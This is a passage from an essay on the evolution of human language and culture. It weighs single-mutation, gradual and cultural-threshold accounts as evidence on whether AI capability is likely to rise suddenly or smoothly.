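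This tells us about architecture only if we know what changed and how quickly. Researchers disagree about both, and they have defended all four combinations:

| | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | A single mutation made human language possible | An ordinary primate brain grew larger |
| Many parts | Separate mental modules became connected | Modern behaviours appeared one by one, in scattered places |

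"Sudden" has a loose meaning here. A mutation first appears in one person but takes many generations to spread, and a change that took 10,000 years can look instantaneous in the archaeological record.

### A single mutation for language

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick defend the best-known account of a sudden change in one mechanism. The mechanism, which they call *Merge*, combines two elements into one. It can join "the" and "apples" to make {the, apples}, then join "ate" to the result to make {ate, {the, apples}}. Because Merge can work on its own output, it can build sentences of any length.

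In *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014), Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick base their case partly on dates. Anatomically recognisable *Homo sapiens* appeared in Africa around 200,000 years ago, but the earliest objects they consider undisputedly symbolic are pierced shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from about 80,000 years ago. They treat such objects as the best available sign of language. They also point out that a child from any population can learn any language, which suggests that the capacity for language has not changed much since it arose.

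In their 2016 book *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky also argued from the structure of Merge. A person with Merge can form infinitely many sentences, and no series of small steps leads from a finite number to an infinite one. They argued that since Merge cannot exist in part, it must have arrived all at once, through a single mutation that slightly rewired the brain. They inferred the number of steps from the simplicity of the result, as do people who argue from one algorithm to a sudden takeoff.

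But Bolhuis and his colleagues also say that virtually all the other machinery for language was already there. For example, mammals generally may be able to hear the difference between "b" and "p". Our ancestors still lacked Merge, the word-like concepts it combines and a way to express the results. If Merge had a dramatic effect, this was partly because it was one of the last parts of language to arrive.

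### The "no half-Merge" fallacy

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that this argument confuses two kinds of simplicity. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a mental ability computes, the procedure that computes it, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. What Merge computes is simple, but the number of mutations it required depends on the machinery, including brain circuits and genes. They know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour. They add that the same reasoning would imply that counting and walking on two legs each arose from a single mutation, since half-counting and half-walking are also hard to imagine.

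A simple, all-or-nothing ability can therefore have a gradual history, like the skills in the solvable model of networks learning parity.

The infinity in Berwick and Chomsky's argument is also hard to observe. People can follow "the cat the dog chased escaped", but most lose track of "the cat the dog the boy owned chased escaped". An ancestor whose brain could handle only two levels of nesting would have talked much like someone with full Merge and a poor memory. Selection could then have increased the number of levels gradually.

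Martins and Boeckx also sketch a two-step history of Merge. External Merge joins two separate items, while internal Merge reuses an item from inside a structure. In "guess what boys eat", for instance, "what" opens the question but is also the thing eaten. They suggest that external Merge came first because internal Merge produces sentences whose grammatical links cross, as in Swiss German, and these need more memory than the nested sentences that external Merge produces. They claim only that the formal properties of Merge do not rule out these two steps, not that evolution took exactly this path.

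Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reject the two steps. They argue that Merge only puts two things in a set. External Merge adds the condition that the two things must be separate, and internal Merge adds the condition that one must come from inside the other, so each is more complicated than Merge itself. A history that begins with these two operations has extra steps, and Merge itself must still arrive in a single step. Berwick and Chomsky also say that internal Merge produces nested links in ordinary sentences such as "where are you going", so Martins and Boeckx have matched the operations to the wrong kinds of sentence.

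I find this convincing as an objection to the two-step history. But Berwick and Chomsky also agree that a simple operation need not have evolved in few steps, and that many steps came before Merge. Their remaining reason for a single step is that it is the simplest account of Merge in particular. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* disputes even that, because combining items in pairs, repeating the operation without limit and moving words around are separate properties that linguists have grouped under one term.

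### One large mutation or several smaller ones

Berwick and Chomsky had also argued that there was too little time for several mutations. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, granted all of Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and calculated the odds. A mutation has to arise and then spread to become universal, so they multiplied the probability that it arises by the probability that it then spreads.

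Let $s$ be the reproductive advantage a mutation gives. If $s = 1$, carriers have on average twice as many offspring as everyone else. De Boer's team assumed that small advantages are much more common than large ones, with probability density

$$p(s) = 30e^{-30s}.$$

Most new mutations disappear by chance, even useful ones. In a population of more than a few hundred, an advantageous mutation that starts in one person spreads to everyone with a probability of about

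$$1 - e^{-2s/(2+s)},$$

unless its advantage is tiny. These formulas give the following figures:

| Advantage $s$ | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 23% |
| 1 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubled its carriers' offspring would spread about half the time, but it would almost never arise. De Boer and colleagues simulated a population of 1,500, adding up the advantages of successful mutations until the total reached 1. A single mutation was exceedingly unlikely to supply the whole total, but nearly every run included at least one fairly large mutation, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4. With these settings, the average mutation that spreads has an advantage of about 0.065, so it takes around 16 of them to reach the total. Several can spread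 at the same time, so a short period is not evidence for a single large mutation.

The number 30 is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from a small dataset on a virus, which gave estimates between 37 and 53. De Boer's team chose a lower value to avoid a bias against large mutations. If the right number for humans were 10, the probability of a mutation with an advantage of 1 would be about 1 in 22,000 instead of 1 in 10 trillion.

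The model also measures a mutation's size by how many more offspring its carriers have, which may differ greatly from its eventual importance. Suppose Merge gave its first carriers only 10% more offspring. About one in 20 beneficial mutations would be at least that large, and Merge could still have transformed human life many generations later. The result therefore counts against a single mutation with an enormous immediate benefit, but a single mutation with a modest immediate benefit remains possible.

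### A larger brain of the same kind

The evidence on brain size fits gradual change better. In *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2012) argues that our brain follows the usual primate plan. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and its cortex has the expected volume of grey and white matter. The cortex also has a normal share of the brain's neurons.

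The human cortex stands out only in its total number of neurons. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* quotes Herculano-Houzel's figures of 16 billion cortical neurons in humans, 9 billion in gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. If the primate cortex runs on one general learning design, humans have less than twice as many neurons running it as gorillas do.

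*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size of our brain mainly to a simple change in growth, in which a few regulators alter the activity of other genes and the infant brain keeps growing at the fast foetal rate. Our brain still seems to have taken a long time to reach its present size. *A Brain for Speech* describes a gradual increase in brain size and neuron number along the human lineage. However, Bolhuis and colleagues warn that the usual graph of brain size over the last two million years averages several separate lineages, so its steady rise may partly reflect larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones.

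Counting cells also cannot show that the brain uses one mechanism, since a brain with many specialised parts could grow in proportion too. The parts may not have grown in proportion. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* puts the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, at nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But the study that Neuroscience News describes found no such difference in the region's share of volume or neurons. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports researcher Ralph Holloway's view that reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as much as size.

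If size was the main difference, a gradual and fairly small increase in one input had very large effects. This would support premise 4 of the argument for a jump, that a little more input carries a system across the human range. But AI Impacts doubts that individual intelligence explains our success. Groups of people may have become much more capable because they could share what they learned.

### Connected modules and scattered evidence

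The archaeologist Steven Mithen proposed that a mind with many parts changed suddenly. In his 1996 book *The Prehistory of the Mind*, he argued that early humans had separate kinds of intelligence for dealing with people, making tools and understanding nature. A Neanderthal might know a lot about both reindeer and stone, but would not combine this knowledge to design a weapon for hunting reindeer. Mithen thought that these kinds of intelligence became connected in modern humans between about 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, and that art, religion and more specialised tools followed. One of his examples is an ivory figure with a human body and a lion's head, whose maker had to combine ideas about people and animals.

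Connecting modules could have a large effect even if none of them improved. Suppose a mind has four modules with 20 ideas in each. If ideas can combine only within a module, there are 760 possible pairs. If any two of the 80 ideas can combine, there are 3,160 pairs, about four times as many. For combinations of four ideas, there are about 82 times as many. Most combinations would be useless, but inventions that need ideas from several modules would become possible.

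Mithen's account predicts that many new behaviours should appear at about the same time. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in their 2000 paper "The Revolution That Wasn't". They argued that many supposed signs of a revolution 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, including blades, bone tools, pigments, fishing and long-distance trade, had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier. The evidence came from sites far apart in place and time, so they concluded that people in Africa had gradually assembled modern behaviour.

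Martins and Boeckx cite later research that also fits a gradual account. Modern humans may descend from several populations in different parts of Africa, and people left the continent more than once, beginning around 120,000 years ago or earlier. Some archaeologists now think other human species made objects once taken as evidence of a uniquely modern mind. If they are right, a mutation found only in our species cannot explain those objects.

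But archaeology dates behaviour, and a capacity can exist long before its use leaves a trace. Beads survive much better than stories, and a small group may invent something and then die out. Bolhuis and colleagues themselves suggest that our species had the potential for symbolic thought from the start and expressed it only after a cultural stimulus, most plausibly language. The scattered record is good evidence that the behaviour appeared gradually, but it cannot rule out an early, sudden change in the brain.

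### Culture as a threshold

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* points out that in other animal species, a generation may collectively take billions of learning steps, but all of that learning is lost when its members die, and only a slight change in the species' genes remains. Humans pass on much of what they learn, and Hanson also attributes our lead over chimpanzees to this.

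The benefit depends heavily on how accurately people copy one another. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that culture becomes exponentially more useful as copying improves. If each generation learns a skill correctly with probability $q$, the skill lasts on average for

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

generations. At 90% accuracy that is 10 generations, and at 95% it is 20.

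There can be a true threshold if existing skills also help people invent new ones. Suppose a group invents one skill per generation from nothing, plus $g$ new skills for every skill it already has. If it has $K_t$ skills in generation $t$, then

$$K_{t+1} = (q+g)K_t + 1.$$

Let $g$ be 0.04. At 95% copying accuracy, $q+g$ is 0.99, and the group levels off at about 100 skills, where it forgets as many as it invents. At 97%, $q+g$ is 1.01, and the number of skills keeps growing. Starting from 100 skills, the group would reach a million in about 860 generations, or around 21,000 years, unless it ran into some other limit first.

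A slight improvement in memory or attention, or patient teachers, could raise accuracy by those two percentage points. The brain need not change suddenly, and the skills behind good copying could come from several mechanisms. Even after the threshold, each generation knows only about 1 or 2% more than the last. People at the time would see slow, continuous progress, but it would look like a jump compared with millions of years of evolution.

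It is unclear where AI would meet a similar threshold. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, so they never had to overcome inaccurate copying. But a language model that cannot learn while in use is more like the animals that lose what they learn. Developers can partly make up for this by training later models on what earlier ones wrote.

### What natural selection favoured

Christiano objects to using human evolution as evidence for a jump because natural selection was not favouring the abilities that now matter to us. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes may have existed that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three, but selection would have done little to preserve them. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve quickly.

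Even then, selection worked mostly on individuals, who gain far less than their group does from passing on knowledge, but AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly than our ancestors' technological ability did. AI Impacts makes a similar objection and adds that selecting for human-like success could probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like people but somewhat less capable. Our ancestors may have skipped that stage only because nothing selected for it.

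Ngo questions both halves of this argument. He considers three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and estimates how likely each is to be the most important. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour culture, 40% to culture not being very useful to animals whose other mental and social skills are well below ours, and 15% to culture being too complex for them to acquire. Either of the last two would support a fast takeoff, because an AI might gain little from some ability until its other skills were good enough, and then gain a great deal.

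He also doubts that AI developers would find every simple, powerful change, and puts the chance that they will continually pursue all such changes at 30%. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks, and researchers in other sciences have overlooked similarly important ideas. Ngo suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted that it could bring chimpanzees huge benefits.

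Machine learning may make such oversights more likely. Training sets the details of a neural network, so researchers have a poor understanding of how it works and may not notice what it lacks. Even if they know which ability they want, they may be unable to train for it directly and may choose tasks that are easier to score instead. Training could then neglect a valuable ability, much as natural selection did. Ngo adds that if insights and compute strengthen each other, a late insight causes a bigger jump. The Transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs has since given this idea some support.

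But an oversight is not enough to cause a jump if developers find a weak version of the missing ability first. Ngo also acknowledges that people can fill the gaps in an AI's skills, whereas an animal must rely on its own skills for everything. He calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and says that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

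A design that investors ignore, such as the one Byrnes expects, is closer to the chimpanzee's position. But that would be true whether the design was a unified learner or a collection of parts.

Human evolution gives little support to the idea that a single architecture implies a sudden jump in capability, even if Bolhuis and his colleagues are right about Merge. On their account, the language faculty arose roughly 100,000 years ago and has not detectably changed since. With this same architecture, people lived for nearly 90,000 years without farming, then went from the first farms to the Moon in about 12,000.
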